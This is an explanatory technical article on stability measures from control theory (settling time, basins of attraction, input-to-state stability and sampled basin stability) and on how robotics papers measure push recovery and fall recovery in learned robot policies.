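# Settling time, basins of attraction and perturbation recovery as stability measures for learned policies

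## What stability means in control theory, and what a learned policy changes

In control engineering, a system is stable if it returns to its intended behaviour after a disturbance. Engineers have more than a century of theory about stability and a small set of measures for it. Settling time is how long the system takes to return. The basin of attraction is the set of starting conditions from which it returns. In perturbation tests, an experimenter deliberately pushes the machine or corrupts a sensor reading to see how it recovers in practice. Researchers now apply the same measures to learned policies. A policy is a function that maps observations to actions. A learned policy is produced by training, usually as a neural network, whereas a classical controller is derived from a designer's equations. Learned policies control legged robots, robot arms and other machines whose actions change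 what they sense next.

### A pole on a cart

A controller can keep a pole hinged to a cart from falling by accelerating the cart underneath it. A sensor reads the pole's angle, the controller sets an acceleration, the acceleration changes the angle, and the new angle determines the next command. This cycle is a closed loop. A cart that replayed a fixed list of accelerations, with no sensor, would run in open loop. Åström and Murray (2008) warn in *Feedback Systems* that reasoning from cause to effect is tricky in a closed loop because the controller and the machine affect each other, so engineers have to analyse the system as a whole. Stability is therefore a property of the control policy and the machine together. The same policy with a heavier pole forms a different closed loop and may not keep the pole up.

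Their textbook model of the pole, in units scaled so that gravity equals one, is

θ″ = sin θ − cθ′ + u cos θ

where θ is the angle from upright, θ′ its rate of change, c the friction in the hinge and u the acceleration that the controller commands. The pair (θ, θ′) is the state x: the numbers that, together with the control law, fix everything the pole does next. Once a policy computes u from the state, the whole loop reduces to one equation, ẋ = F(x).

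An equilibrium is a state xₑ in which nothing changes, so F(xₑ) = 0. With the cart idle, the pole has two kinds of equilibrium, hanging down and standing upright, and it stays near only the hanging one after a small push. Caltech's *New Dynamic Behavior*, an online summary of a chapter of the textbook, defines an equilibrium as stable if every motion that starts near it stays near it. It is asymptotically stable if those motions also converge to it, so that x(t) → xₑ as t → ∞. The controller has to make the upright position asymptotically stable.

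A simple law will do it: u = −k₁θ − k₂θ′, which pushes back in proportion to the lean and to the speed of the lean. Near upright, sin θ is close to θ and cos θ is close to 1, so the model becomes

θ″ + (c + k₂)θ′ + (k₁ − 1)θ = 0

When k₁ is greater than 1, the feedback is strong enough to overcome gravity, and this is the equation of a spring with a damper. Its standard form is θ″ + 2ζω₀θ′ + ω₀²θ = 0. The natural frequency ω₀ sets how quickly the pole would swing without damping, and the damping ratio ζ sets how fast the swings die out.

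Many machines have no resting state. A walking robot instead repeats a motion, so that x(t + T) = x(t) for some period T. This motion is a stable limit cycle if nearby motions converge to it. Rewriting an oscillator from Åström and Murray in polar form gives r′ = r(1 − r²), where r is the distance from the origin. This distance grows inside the unit circle and shrinks outside it, so the system ends up going round the circle from every starting point except the origin. After a push along the circle, the system resumes the same motion but stays permanently ahead of or behind where it would have been. Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, notes that linear systems cannot produce stable limit cycles, which is one reason legged locomotion needs nonlinear tools.

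Asymptotic stability concerns starts near the equilibrium and is silent on how near. The basin of attraction (also called the region of attraction) fills that gap. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, a preprint, define it for an equilibrium at zero as the set

R = { x : φ(t; x) → 0 as t → ∞ }

where φ(t; x) is the state at time t after a start at x. For a stable linear system R is the entire state space. For the pole on a real cart it is much smaller, and the model shows why. Suppose the cart can accelerate at no more than half of gravity. At angle θ gravity contributes sin θ and the cart can oppose it with at most 0.5 cos θ, so a pole that starts from rest with tan θ above 0.5, about 27 degrees, falls past the horizontal whatever the controller commands. No amount of tuning or training moves that limit. A poor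 controller can of course have a basin well inside it.

Plotting a basin exactly would mean solving the equations from every start. A Lyapunov function avoids this. It is an energy-like function V of the state that is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and falling along every motion:

V̇(x) = ∇V(x) · F(x) < 0 for x ≠ 0

For the controlled pole near upright, the natural candidate is V = ½θ′² + ½ω₀²θ², the energy of the equivalent spring. Differentiating it and substituting the equation of motion gives V̇ = −2ζω₀θ′². This is negative except when the pole pauses at the end of a swing, where it is zero, so the strict condition fails. The Krasovskii–LaSalle principle, which the Caltech summary also covers, still proves that the pole returns to upright, because the motion must converge to a set in which it could remain with V̇ at zero for ever, and the pole can stay at rest only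 when upright. A Lyapunov function also identifies part of the basin of attraction. If V decreases everywhere in a closed and bounded region V ≤ c except at the equilibrium, then every trajectory that starts in the region returns to the equilibrium, although the true basin may be far larger. There is no known general method for finding V, and the search for one for a neural controller is a research field in itself.

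A basin describes one disturbance that then stops. Wind, sensor noise and a motor that delivers slightly less than its command do not stop, and for these the useful property is input-to-state stability. Sontag (2021), in *The ISS Philosophy as a Unifying Framework for Stability-Like Behavior*, defines it by the bound

|x(t)| ≤ max{ β(|x(0)|, t), γ(‖u‖) }

in which u now stands for the disturbance and ‖u‖ for its largest size. The β term depends on the starting error and shrinks to zero with time. The γ term grows with the disturbance and is zero when there is none. Early on the starting error dominates. Later the state stays within a distance that depends only on how hard the disturbance pushes.

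Linear systems that are stable when undisturbed also have this property, but nonlinear ones may not. Sontag's counterexample is the one-variable system ẋ = −x + (x² + 1)u. With u at zero, x decays exponentially from any start, but with u held at one, x grows to infinity. Even a disturbance that fades to zero can make x diverge. With u(t) = 1/√(2t + 2) and a start at √2, the solution is x(t) = √(2t + 2), which grows without limit. Sontag obtains this system from an ordinary design method, in which a feedback law cancels the nonlinear part of the machine, and the disturbance enters as an error in the commanded action. Adding the term −x to the feedback law produces ẋ = −2x − x³ + (x² + 1)u, where the cubic term outweighs the disturbance and the bound holds. Both controllers bring x to zero in an undisturbed test, so such a test would not reveal the first controller's sensitivity to disturbances.

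### The step response

To put numbers on speed, engineers look at the step response: what the output does when an input jumps from one constant value to another. For the pole, let a steady breeze start at time zero and push with constant strength d. Take ω₀ = 4 rad/s and ζ = 0.5, which in the model above (with its time unit read as one second) means k₁ = 17 and c + k₂ = 4. The lean then obeys

θ″ + 4θ′ + 16θ = d

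and the pole ends up tilted into a constant lean of d/16. That final lean is the steady-state value. The controller was supposed to hold the pole upright, so d/16 is also the steady-state error, the gap between where the output ends and where it should be. Stiffer feedback makes it smaller but this control law never removes it.

The pole swings past its final position before it settles. Overshoot is the amount by which the output first exceeds its final value, as a fraction of that value. For a system of this kind it equals exp(−πζ/√(1 − ζ²)), according to course notes from the University of Illinois. At ζ = 0.5 the overshoot is about 16 per cent, whatever the natural frequency.

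Settling time, in Åström and Murray's definition, is the time the output needs to get within 2 per cent of its final value and stay there for all future times. The margin of 2 per cent is the tolerance band. A quick estimate follows from the fact that the swings shrink in proportion to e^(−ζω₀t). Lecture notes from the University of South Australia work out the simplest case, a plain exponential with time constant τ, where the error falls to 2 per cent after τ ln 50, or roughly 4τ. Here τ = 1/(ζω₀), so the settling time is about

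4/(ζω₀) = 4/(0.5 × 4) = 2 s

Solving the equation exactly gives 2.02 seconds, so the rule is good in this case. The lean first enters the band at 0.59 seconds but overshoots it, peaking at 0.91 seconds. It then comes back, dips 2.7 per cent below its final value at 1.81 seconds, and enters the band for good at 2.02 seconds. The definition requires the lean to stay in the band because timing only to the first entry would make the system seem more than three times as fast.

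Settling time also depends on the width of the band. Some authors use 1 or 5 per cent, for which the exponential estimate gives 2.3 or 1.5 seconds with the same pole. After a single push, unlike in a steady breeze, the final value is upright, an angle of zero, so a band defined as a percentage of it has zero width. The experimenter then has to state the band in degrees or as a share of the initial error. Settling time is also measured relative to the final value, not the target, so a system can settle quickly and still have a large steady-state error.

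The Illinois notes restrict these formulas to second-order systems without zeros (roughly, systems where the input acts on the output directly and not also through its own rate of change) and treat them as rough guides elsewhere. Åström and Murray add that overshoot and settling time are independent of step size only if the system is linear. For a nonlinear system, a settling time measured after a gentle push can't be assumed to hold after a hard one.

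### Whether, from how far, how fast

Asymptotic stability, the basin of attraction and settling time describe separate properties of a system. Asymptotic stability means that the system returns to equilibrium, at least after small disturbances, and input-to-state stability extends the analysis to disturbances that persist. The basin of attraction describes how far from equilibrium the system can start and still return, and settling time is how long the return takes.

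A good result on one of these measures is poor evidence about the others. For example, an engineer can shorten the pole's settling time by raising the feedback gains, but this doesn't change the 27-degree limit, which is set by the cart's motor.

Ecologists had the same confusion over the word "resilience". *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (Holling, 1996) separates two meanings, a distinction Holling first drew in 1973. Engineering resilience is resistance to disturbance near an equilibrium and the speed of return to it. Ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance a system can absorb before it shifts into a different regime. The ecology site CASCADIS links engineering resilience to return time and ecological resilience to the size of the basin of attraction.

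Holling concludes from his cases that ecological resilience can fall even while engineering resilience is high. On the semi-arid grasslands of east and south Africa, wild herds grazed in intense bursts, which preserved deep-rooted grasses that tolerate drought. Ranchers replaced this with steady, moderate grazing by cattle. Output rose, but drought-sensitive grasses took over, and a drought that the land would once have withstood could then turn it into shrubland. The mechanism he describes is biological, but the same caution applies to measuring a robot's stability, because a record of quick recoveries from small disturbances contains no information about the edge of the basin.

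### Where a learned policy comes from

In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. The designer writes a reward function, for instance one point for every time step in which the pole is within ten degrees of upright. The policy then controls the system, often in simulation, through many rollouts, a rollout being one run from a starting state to an end. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, a tutorial preprint, write the quantity to maximise as

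E[ Σ γᵗ r(xₜ, uₜ) ]

Here r is the reward at step t for taking action uₜ in state xₜ, and γ is now a discount factor below one that makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over the starting states and any randomness in the system or the policy. In the widely used actor-critic methods, one network (the actor) chooses actions while another (the critic) estimates the long-run reward from each action. Training shifts the actor towards actions with high estimates.

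Behaviour cloning trains a policy without a reward. A person or an existing controller performs the task while a recorder stores pairs of observations and actions. Training then adjusts the policy to reproduce the recorded actions, typically by minimising the average squared difference between the policy's action and the demonstrator's. The policy is fitted only to the situations in the recordings, so if the demonstrator never let the pole lean past five degrees, the data contain no example of what to do at ten.

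Researchers usually report the result as an average reward or as a task success rate, the share of rollouts that achieve the goal. We cannot answer any of the three questions from either number. Under the ten-degree reward, a policy that brings the pole to rest in one second earns the same full score as one that swings it back and forth by five degrees forever, so a full score does not show that the pole returns to rest. The average also depends on which starting states the experimenter chose. If they all lie within three degrees of upright, even a perfect score does not show what happens after a push to fifteen degrees. Nor does a success counted at the end of a ten-second rollout show how quickly the pole recovered, since it is recorded the same way whether the pole steadied after one second or nine.

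Discounting adds another difficulty during training because it gives late failures little weight. Suppose a policy balancing a pole acts 50 times a second and earns one point for every step the pole stays upright, with γ set to 0.99. The first ten seconds then account for 99.3 per cent of the maximum discounted reward of an endless rollout, so a policy that drops the pole after ten seconds scores almost as well as one that never drops it.

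Maximizing reward sometimes also ensures stability. Vernade and colleagues give the example of the linear-quadratic regulator, a classical method for a linear system with a known model, in which the designer penalizes deviation from the target and control effort, with no discounting. The lowest achievable future cost from each state is a Lyapunov function, because along the optimal motion it falls at every step by exactly the cost incurred at that step. This stability proof requires the whole cost function and the model behind it, and a single average over rollouts provides neither. Vernade and colleagues also note that the control literature contains many designs that are optimal on paper but lack robust stability. They attribute part of the difference to research culture, since control theorists expect a mathematical certificate and reinforcement learning researchers expect performance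 on a benchmark. According to Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, most learning-based controllers have no formal stability guarantee.

The classical analysis behind such guarantees assumes four conditions, which the pole on its cart easily meets. The engineer has a model of the system, here one line of trigonometry. The target, either a resting state or a repeating motion, is fixed in advance. Sensors measure the full state, here the pole's angle and angular speed. The controller is simple enough to analyse on paper, since it has just two gains, k₁ and k₂.

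## How large a disturbance a policy survives

One line of trigonometry was enough to find the edge of the pole's basin of attraction, but a humanoid robot is too complex for that. The Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, has 29 motorised joints, so its state includes 58 numbers for joint positions and speeds alone, and its equations of motion change whenever a foot lands or lifts. Experimenters therefore look for the edge by disturbing the robot, usually with a push, and watching whether it recovers.

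### What a push does

To specify a push, the experimenter chooses its force, its duration, its direction, the point on the body where it lands and, if the robot is walking, the moment in the gait. Force times duration is the impulse J, measured in newton-seconds. If no other force acts in the meantime, the impulse equals the robot's mass times its change in velocity:

J = F × Δt = m × Δv

A force of 150 newtons for 0.1 seconds is an impulse of 15 newton-seconds, which would set the 35-kilogram G1 moving at 0.43 metres per second.

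Whether that speed is dangerous depends on where the robot can put its feet. The capture point is the spot on the floor where the robot must step to bring itself to rest. In the simplest model, which treats the robot as an inverted pendulum, this spot is v/√(g/h) from the point below the centre of mass, where v is the horizontal speed and h the height of the centre of mass. With h at 0.7 metres, the push above moves the capture point by 11 centimetres. The robot can recover by using its ankles if the capture point is still under its feet, but otherwise it has to step or use its arms and torso. The preprint *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (Poddar, McCrory and colleagues, 2026) built the capture point into the reward for a policy on another Unitree humanoid, the H1-2. In simulation, the robot used its ankles to absorb pushes of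 50 to 100 newtons, its hips for pushes up to about 200 and steps for pushes up to about 300. Against stronger pushes, it braced with its hands before standing up again.

The equation for J is only a rough guide for a robot on the ground, because the floor pushes back through the feet and the policy can act before a long push ends. Most of the policies in this section choose 50 actions per second. At that rate, an 800-newton push lasting 20 milliseconds spans one action and an 80-newton push lasting 200 milliseconds spans ten, so they disturb the robot differently even though both have an impulse of 16 newton-seconds.

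### A repeatable test

For years most researchers demonstrated robustness with videos, often of a person shoving the robot. *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking* (van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues, 2024) proposed a cheap test that other laboratories could repeat. A rope attached to the robot at a height of 122 centimetres connects it to a weight held up by magnets. When the weight drops, it pulls the robot with a known force, and a microcontroller disconnects the weight after a set time.

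They applied it to Digit, Agility's humanoid robot, while the robot stood still. They pulled it forwards, backwards and to each side with a force of 79 to 214 newtons for 200 to 500 milliseconds. The largest force was about half the robot's weight. A trial counted as a success if the robot did not fall. They tested each combination of force, duration and direction up to five times, but stopped testing that combination after the first fall to protect the hardware.

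The result of five trials depends heavily on chance. A controller that survives a given pull 80 per cent of the time has a one-in-three chance of passing all five (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Stopping at the first fall also lowers the score. For the same controller, successes divided by trials run would average 64 per cent, because later successes can't offset the fall.

Van Marum and colleagues compared the manufacturer's controller with two learned policies, one whose reward imposed a clock-like stepping rhythm and one with a less restrictive reward. The less restrictive policy did better than the clocked one against forward and backward pulls. Against sideways pulls, it was much stronger on one side than the other, and it survived some pulls while failing smaller ones. With so few trials, part of this unevenness may be chance. It may also be real, since a basin of attraction can have an irregular shape.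 A slightly harder pull can make a robot step where a softer one leaves it trying to balance in place.

The test also applied larger impulses than those used in training. The policy had trained with random pushes of 200 to 800 newtons that lasted a single 20-millisecond step. Because these pushes were so brief, their impulses were only 4 to 16 newton-seconds, compared with about 16 to 107 in the test. Van Marum and colleagues retrained the policy with the same reward and with pushes of 20 to 200 newtons for 200 to 500 milliseconds. The new policy survived every pull in the test, and then pulls of 258 newtons for half a second in all directions, the most their device could deliver. Earlier informal trials had led them to believe that more varied pushes in training made no difference. The improvement is real, but the new training pushes closely matched the test, so it is little evidence of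 robustness to other kinds of disturbance. The policy's limit for this kind of pull is unknown but lies above 129 newton-seconds.

### The impulse threshold

An impulse threshold summarizes a set of push tests as the largest impulse that the robot survives at a stated success rate. Results in *RecoverFormer* (Liu, 2026) show that the choice of rate matters a great deal. This preprint describes a policy for the G1 that bases each action on the last second of sensor readings. Liu tested it only in simulation, with 0.1-second pushes to the torso from eight directions and 200 episodes at each force. An episode counted as a success if the robot never tilted more than 45 degrees and was standing stably again within ten seconds.

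The policy recovered every time at 50 and 100 newtons. Its success rate was 85 per cent at 150 newtons, 79 per cent at 200, and 68 per cent at both 250 and 300. Linear interpolation gives a threshold of about 12 newton-seconds for 95 per cent success and 19 for 80 per cent. The threshold for 50 per cent is above 30 newton-seconds, the largest impulse tested. Because the threshold varies so much with the chosen success rate, it means little unless that rate is also reported.

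On real hardware, experimenters often raise the force step by step until the robot falls, because this keeps the number of falls small. The result of a single sequence is very noisy. If an experimenter gave Liu's policy one push at each force, from 50 newtons upwards, and stopped at the first fall, the reported success rates imply that the policy would fall at 150 newtons in 15 per cent of sequences and survive every push through 300 newtons in 31 per cent. From one sequence, the experimenter could therefore report a limit of 100 newtons or find no limit up to 300 newtons.

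Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion*, repeated the process many times on a small physical robot. Bolt has two legs, no arms and point feet, so it has no flat sole to lean on. The experimenters pushed its body with a stick that measured the force, and increased the force in different directions until the robot fell. Because a hand-held push has no constant force, they added up the readings over the push:

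J = δt × Σ (fᵢ + fᵢ₋₁)/2

Here δt is the time between force readings, and each term in the sum is the average of two neighbouring readings. After more than 300 pushes, they reported the largest impulse that Bolt survived in each 45-degree sector.

They divided these impulses by the robot's weight, which makes robots of different sizes easier to compare. Their example, an impulse equal to 4 per cent of body weight applied for one second, changes the speed of a robot of any mass by 0.39 metres per second. Training had included sudden changes of up to 0.5 metres per second along each horizontal axis, so it covered disturbances of this size.

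Bolt withstood pushes to its back and sides better than pushes to its front. It was also weak at the corners, with one exception that Roux and colleagues attribute to too little data in that sector. One lucky recovery can set the maximum, the largest push survived in a sector, and sectors with more pushes have more chances of such a recovery. The maximum also doesn't show how often Bolt recovers from pushes of that size. The same 300 pushes could have supported a better measure, such as a curve of the probability of falling against impulse, fitted separately for each sector.

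### Success envelopes

How strong a push a robot can withstand usually depends on the push's direction. Researchers show this on a polar plot, where the angle is the direction of the push and the radius is its strength. They trace a line, called the success envelope, where the success rate falls to a chosen level.

In the preprint *LocoWM*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) plotted 50 per cent envelopes for the Unitree Go2-W, a four-legged robot with wheels for feet, carrying a loose object on a platform on its back. Their system, also called LocoWM, adds two networks to a trained driving policy. One predicts the body's tilt and acceleration over the next 100 milliseconds, and the other uses that prediction to correct the policy's action. In simulation, they pushed the robot's torso with varying force and from varying directions as it drove at 0.5 metres per second. LocoWM's envelope was wider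 in nearly every direction than those of a policy trained in one stage and two correction methods without prediction. All the methods tolerated stronger pushes from the side than from the front or back.

In these tests, success meant that the object stayed on the platform. A robot can drop its load and stay upright, so the envelope does not show the limit of the robot's own balance. Zhao and colleagues also ran a tray-carrying task on a simulated G1, where the object had to stay above 0.7 metres and within 40 degrees of upright throughout the run. When pushes hit the robot, the plain locomotion policy succeeded in 12.5 per cent of runs, compared with 82.8 per cent with LocoWM and 80.9 per cent with an earlier correction method. On the physical Go2-W, Zhao and colleagues showed a bottle staying in place after a push from each of four directions, but this demonstration did not measure how large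 a push the system could withstand.

Spoljaric, Yan and Lee (2025) found the opposite pattern in a conventional walking quadruped. All their policies coped better with pushes along the direction of walking than with pushes from the side. In *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning*, they trained policies that set the stiffness of the robot's joints as well as their positions. The simulated robot walked at 0.3 metres per second for five seconds. A push of 50 to 300 newtons hit it for 0.1 seconds from a random horizontal direction, at a random moment between 2.5 and 3.5 seconds, so that no single posture would bias the result. A run succeeded if the robot was still walking at the end. They then fitted a standard classifier to the results to draw a boundary between falls and recoveries, with 90 per cent confidence.

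The two findings can both be true, because the studies used different robots (one wheeled, one legged) and scored different things (a loose object in one, the robot's walk in the other). Either difference could reverse the pattern.

### Why the numbers don't transfer between papers

The table sets the tests side by side.

| Test | Push | What counts as success | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
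| van Marum and colleagues: Digit, standing, hardware | 79–214 N for 0.2–0.5 s | Robot does not fall | Success rate for each force, duration and direction |
| Roux and colleagues: Bolt, hardware | Hand-held stick, force raised until a fall | Robot does not fall | Largest impulse survived in each 45° sector, relative to weight |
| Zhao and colleagues: Go2-W, driving, simulation | Range of forces and directions | Object stays on the platform | Force at 50% success in each direction |
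| Liu: G1, simulation | 50–300 N for 0.1 s | Tilt within 45°, stable standing within 10 s | Success rate at each force |
| Spoljaric and colleagues: quadruped, walking, simulation | 50–300 N for 0.1 s | Robot still walking at the end of 5 s | Success rate over all pushes below each force |

Even the last two rows, with the same forces and duration, can't be compared directly. Liu's 68 per cent success rate is for pushes of exactly 300 newtons. The best-tracking policy of Spoljaric and colleagues, which sets one stiffness per leg, scored 85.7 per cent, but that is an average over all pushes below 300 newtons, including gentle ones. If the forces were spread evenly over the range, the published averages imply a success rate of about 59 per cent between 250 and 300 newtons.

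Criteria for recovery differ just as much. If the H1-2 robot braces with its hands after a hard push and then gets up, Poddar and colleagues count a recovery, while Van Marum and colleagues would probably count a fall. The height of the push also matters. In further simulations by Poddar and colleagues, pushes 0.6 metres up the body were the hardest to survive and pushes at −0.2 metres the easiest, because a force above the centre of mass also rotates the body. Few papers report the height of the push with their robustness figures.

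Liu reports two different success rates for 150-newton pushes under normal conditions, 85.0 per cent in one set of runs and 93.5 per cent in another. With 200 episodes in each set, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a hundred times, so the sets probably differed in some way that the preprint doesn't describe. Liu also reports 100 per cent recovery at every force from 100 to 300 newtons in a room with walls, and attributes this to a part of the network that learned to identify surfaces worth leaning on while training on open floor. However, the preprint describes the reward for useful contact as active only where there are walls or clutter. It is hard to see how training on open floor could have taught the network this skill, so the result needs independent replication.

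Comparisons within a single test are more reliable, because the robot, the push and the criterion are the same for every policy. *Configuration Path Control* (Pankov, 2022) added a stabilising feedback law to trained policies for a simulated two-legged walker, using only data from their training. The stabilised policies tolerated disturbances two to four times as large as the originals did. Such a ratio is useful even to a reader who can't use the absolute numbers, although it still depends on the kind of disturbance.

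### From pushes to basin stability

Push tests cover only a small part of the basin of attraction. A short push to the torso changes the body's velocity and leaves almost everything else as it was. The experimenter can vary the push's strength, direction, height and timing, but the state space has dozens of dimensions, and these pushes never produce some states, such as a robot with one leg trapped under its body.

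The largest kick that a pole on a cart survives depends on how the pole is leaning. With the cart's acceleration limited to half of gravity, as in the earlier example, and no friction in the hinge, an upright pole survives a kick that gives it a speed of up to 0.49 in the model's scaled units. If the pole is already leaning 15 degrees, the limit is 0.21 in the direction of the lean and 0.75 in the opposite direction. Testing only upright poles covers one slice of the possible starting states and misses the last two limits. Similarly, the push a walking robot can survive depends on when in its gait the push comes.

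Basin stability, a measure that physicists developed for complex systems such as power grids, replaces the slice with a random sample. The experimenter states a probability distribution ρ over perturbed states x. Basin stability is the probability that a state drawn from it lies in the basin B:

b = ∫ 1_B(x) ρ(x) dx

The function 1_B is one inside the basin and zero outside. Nobody has to know the shape of B to estimate the integral. The experimenter draws L states at random, runs the closed loop from each and counts the number s that return. The estimate is s/L, and its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is

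√( b(1 − b)/L )

with s/L standing in for the unknown b. The number of dimensions does not appear in this formula. By contrast, a grid with ten values for each of the G1's 58 joint positions and speeds would need 10⁵⁸ runs.

Poddar and colleagues ran their H1-2 policy in 10,000 simulated trials from varied starting poses and reported a recovery rate of 93.4 per cent. The standard error is √(0.934 × 0.066/10,000), or about 0.25 percentage points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 92.9 to 93.9 per cent. More trials would add little, because any remaining doubt concerns what the trials contained and how the experimenters scored them.

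The formula breaks down when every run succeeds, because it then gives an error of zero. If a policy with a true failure rate of p is tested 300 times, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when p is 0.0099, so a policy that recovers in all 300 trials could still, at 95 per cent confidence, fail about once in a hundred times. For L runs without a failure, the upper limit is approximately 3/L. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, which is feasible in simulation but not on a robot that someone has to push by hand. Poddar and colleagues also tested their policy on the physical H1-2, which stood up in all ten attempts, although in three of them the joints then began to oscillate and the operators stepped in as a precaution. Ten successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26 per cent.

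### Recovery from fallen poses

In research on learned robot policies, the closest work to basin stability is on getting up after a fall, where experimenters start the robot in thousands of random poses. Deng, Rossini and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning to Recover* with two simulated wheeled quadrupeds, the Go2-W and KYON, which is under development at the Italian Institute of Technology. They gave the robot a random orientation and random joint angles, switched off its motors and dropped it from 1.1 metres. After two seconds, the robot lay collapsed on the ground and the policy took over.

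The drop is a sensible way to choose ρ. Joint angles drawn at random would often put a leg through the floor or leave the robot in a position that no fall could produce. Letting the robot drop and settle yields poses in which it might end up after a fall. But every start is nearly motionless, so the test doesn't cover recovery while the robot is still rolling.

The policy had four seconds to get up. At the last time step, the robot's body had to be more than 0.42 metres off the ground, its joint angles had to be within 0.5 radians of the standing pose, and no joint could be moving faster than 0.1 radians per second. Deng and colleagues tested a reward scheme that puts little weight on the correct pose early in an episode and more later on, which leaves the robot free to roll and swing first. On KYON, the policy trained with this scheme met the conditions from 99.1 per cent of 2,048 starting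 states, compared with 96.4 per cent for a policy trained without it. The difference of 2.7 points is nearly six standard errors, so it is not plausibly due to chance. On the Go2-W, the rates were 97.8 and 94.1 per cent.

Deng and colleagues also tested KYON in simulation on boxes, slopes, stairs and rough ground that it had not met in training. Its recovery rate dropped from 99.1 to 78.6 per cent, and it often fell again after getting up, especially on stairs. The drop is not purely an effect of the terrain, because the criterion for recovery also lost its conditions on height and joint speed and gained one on the body's orientation. The policy trained without the new reward scheme reached 61.8 per cent on the same ground.

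### What random sampling can miss

#### The choice of distribution

Basin stability depends on both the policy and the distribution of starting states. In the earlier example, the best possible controller can recover a pole released from rest at up to 26.6 degrees. If the starting angles are spread evenly up to 20 degrees either side, its basin stability is 100 per cent. This falls to 89 per cent with a range of 30 degrees and to 66 per cent with a range of 40 degrees, although the basin is the same.

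The H1-2 policy shows the same effect. Poddar and colleagues moved it to a second simulator, MuJoCo, and started it from standing, squatting, kneeling, sitting and lying on its back. Without pushes, it recovered every time. With pushes of more than 100 newtons, it recovered in less than a quarter of runs from sitting or lying, but from standing or squatting it recovered in more than half even at 200 newtons. Each rate is a valid estimate for some distribution of postures and pushes, but averaging them would require an assumption about how often the robot is pushed in each posture.

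The best test distribution reflects the disturbances the robot will meet in use. If these are unknown, separate success rates for each kind of starting state and each push strength are more informative than a single average.

#### Runs that end too soon

A basin of attraction includes states that return slowly, but every run has a finite length, so a slow return can look like a failure. Poddar and colleagues say that in most of the failures in their 10,000 trials, the robot was stuck in a position from which it could not finish getting up before the episode ended. In a separate breakdown of how episodes ended, 93.4 per cent reached the time limit and 6.7 per cent stopped early because the robot's centre of mass had not risen for two seconds. The reported recovery rate is also 93.4 per cent, which suggests that it may count robots that avoided getting stuck, a weaker achievement than standing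 stably.

A test run can also end before the robot falls. In the test by Spoljaric and colleagues, runs ended 1.5 to 2.5 seconds after the push, so a robot that kept stumbling and fell at three seconds would count as a success.

Errors of both kinds are concentrated near the edge of the basin, where the outcome takes longest to become clear. A pole released just inside its limit stays near that angle for a while before moving back towards upright. Each time the starting angle moves ten times closer to the limit, this delay grows by about 2.2 of the model's time units. Longer runs therefore quickly shrink the range of starting angles whose outcome is undecided, but no finite run eliminates it.

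Finite-time basin stability avoids the problem by putting the deadline into the definition. It is the probability that a perturbed system returns within a stated time T:

b(T) = P( τ(x) ≤ T )

where τ(x) is the time the system takes to return from the state x, and is infinite if it never does. A slow return now counts as a failure by definition, which is often what an engineer wants, because a robot that needs an hour to get up is of little use. As T grows, b(T) rises towards ordinary basin stability. The figure of 99.1 per cent for KYON is in effect an estimate of b at four seconds.

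Even with this definition, experimenters need a good criterion of return. No finite run can confirm that a system stays in its tolerance band for ever, so they have to choose how long it must stay there. In their MuJoCo tests, Poddar and colleagues required the centre of mass to stay above 0.85 metres for at least one second, with a vertical speed below 0.1 metres per second and the torso within 72 degrees of vertical. The one-second hold excludes a robot that only bounces through the right height. The 72-degree limit is generous, since Liu treats any torso tilt beyond 45 degrees as a failure.

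#### Fractal and riddled basins

In some nonlinear systems, the basin boundary is fractal, rather than the clean edge assumed so far between starts that return and starts that fail. Strips of starting states that lead to different outcomes alternate at every scale, so a tiny change in the start can change the result.

An experimenter can test for this by running pairs of starts that differ by a small distance ε and counting the share of pairs f(ε) with different outcomes. For small ε the share typically follows a power law:

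f(ε) ∝ ε^α

With a smooth boundary, α is 1, and halving the error in the starting state halves the share of unpredictable runs. α is smaller when the boundary is fractal. At α = 0.1, halving the share requires knowing the starting state about a thousand times more precisely (2¹⁰ = 1,024), an improvement that no robot's sensors can provide.

The estimate s/L still works when the boundary is fractal, provided the boundary has zero volume, as it usually does, because the probability of returning is still well defined and random sampling still converges to it. Predictions about individual starts, however, become unreliable. Two simulators with slightly different contact models may give similar averages but disagree about which starts fall, and replaying a recorded fall on the real robot may not reproduce it.

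A basin is riddled if every neighbourhood of every point in it, however small, contains a positive share of starts that lead somewhere else. A successful run therefore doesn't guarantee success from even the nearest starts. Rounding errors in a simulation or very slight noise in a real machine can change the outcome, so a basin stability computed without noise may have little physical meaning. Riddling needs special conditions, such as an exact symmetry in the equations, and it would be surprising in a robot with friction and imperfect motors.

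Fractal boundaries are a more realistic concern for walking robots, because a small difference in timing can decide which foot lands first. Digit survived larger sideways pulls but not smaller ones, which would fit an intricate boundary, a simple boundary that folds back on itself, or noise in the five trials. Repeating the same pulls many times, with small variations, would help separate these explanations.

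#### Rare failures

Random sampling mostly tests ordinary cases. If a policy fails once in 100,000 starts, a sample of 10,000 will contain no failure nine times out of ten, and the policy will look perfect.

However, failures tend to cluster, and a search can exploit this. The weaker KYON policy failed from 3.6 per cent of starts, about 74 runs, and in most of these the front legs had begun close to their standing pose. The reward penalised movement away from that pose, so the policy kept the front legs still, tried to rise on the hind legs alone and got stuck. An experimenter who sees such a pattern can concentrate further tests on it. An optimiser can also look for failures automatically by adjusting the push or the starting pose to increase a measure of danger, such as peak tilt or the capture point's distance from the feet.

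Counting the failures from such a search would greatly overstate how often they happen in use. Importance sampling corrects for this by drawing starts from a distribution q that favours dangerous states and weighting each failure by ρ(x)/q(x), the ratio of the start's probability in normal use to its probability in the search. Suppose a policy fails from one start in a thousand, and all the failures lie in a region that contains 1 per cent of starts in normal use. Ten thousand ordinary runs would produce about ten failures and give a relative error of roughly 30 per cent in the estimated failure rate. The same number of runs started inside the region would produce about a thousand failures and reduce the error to 3 per cent.

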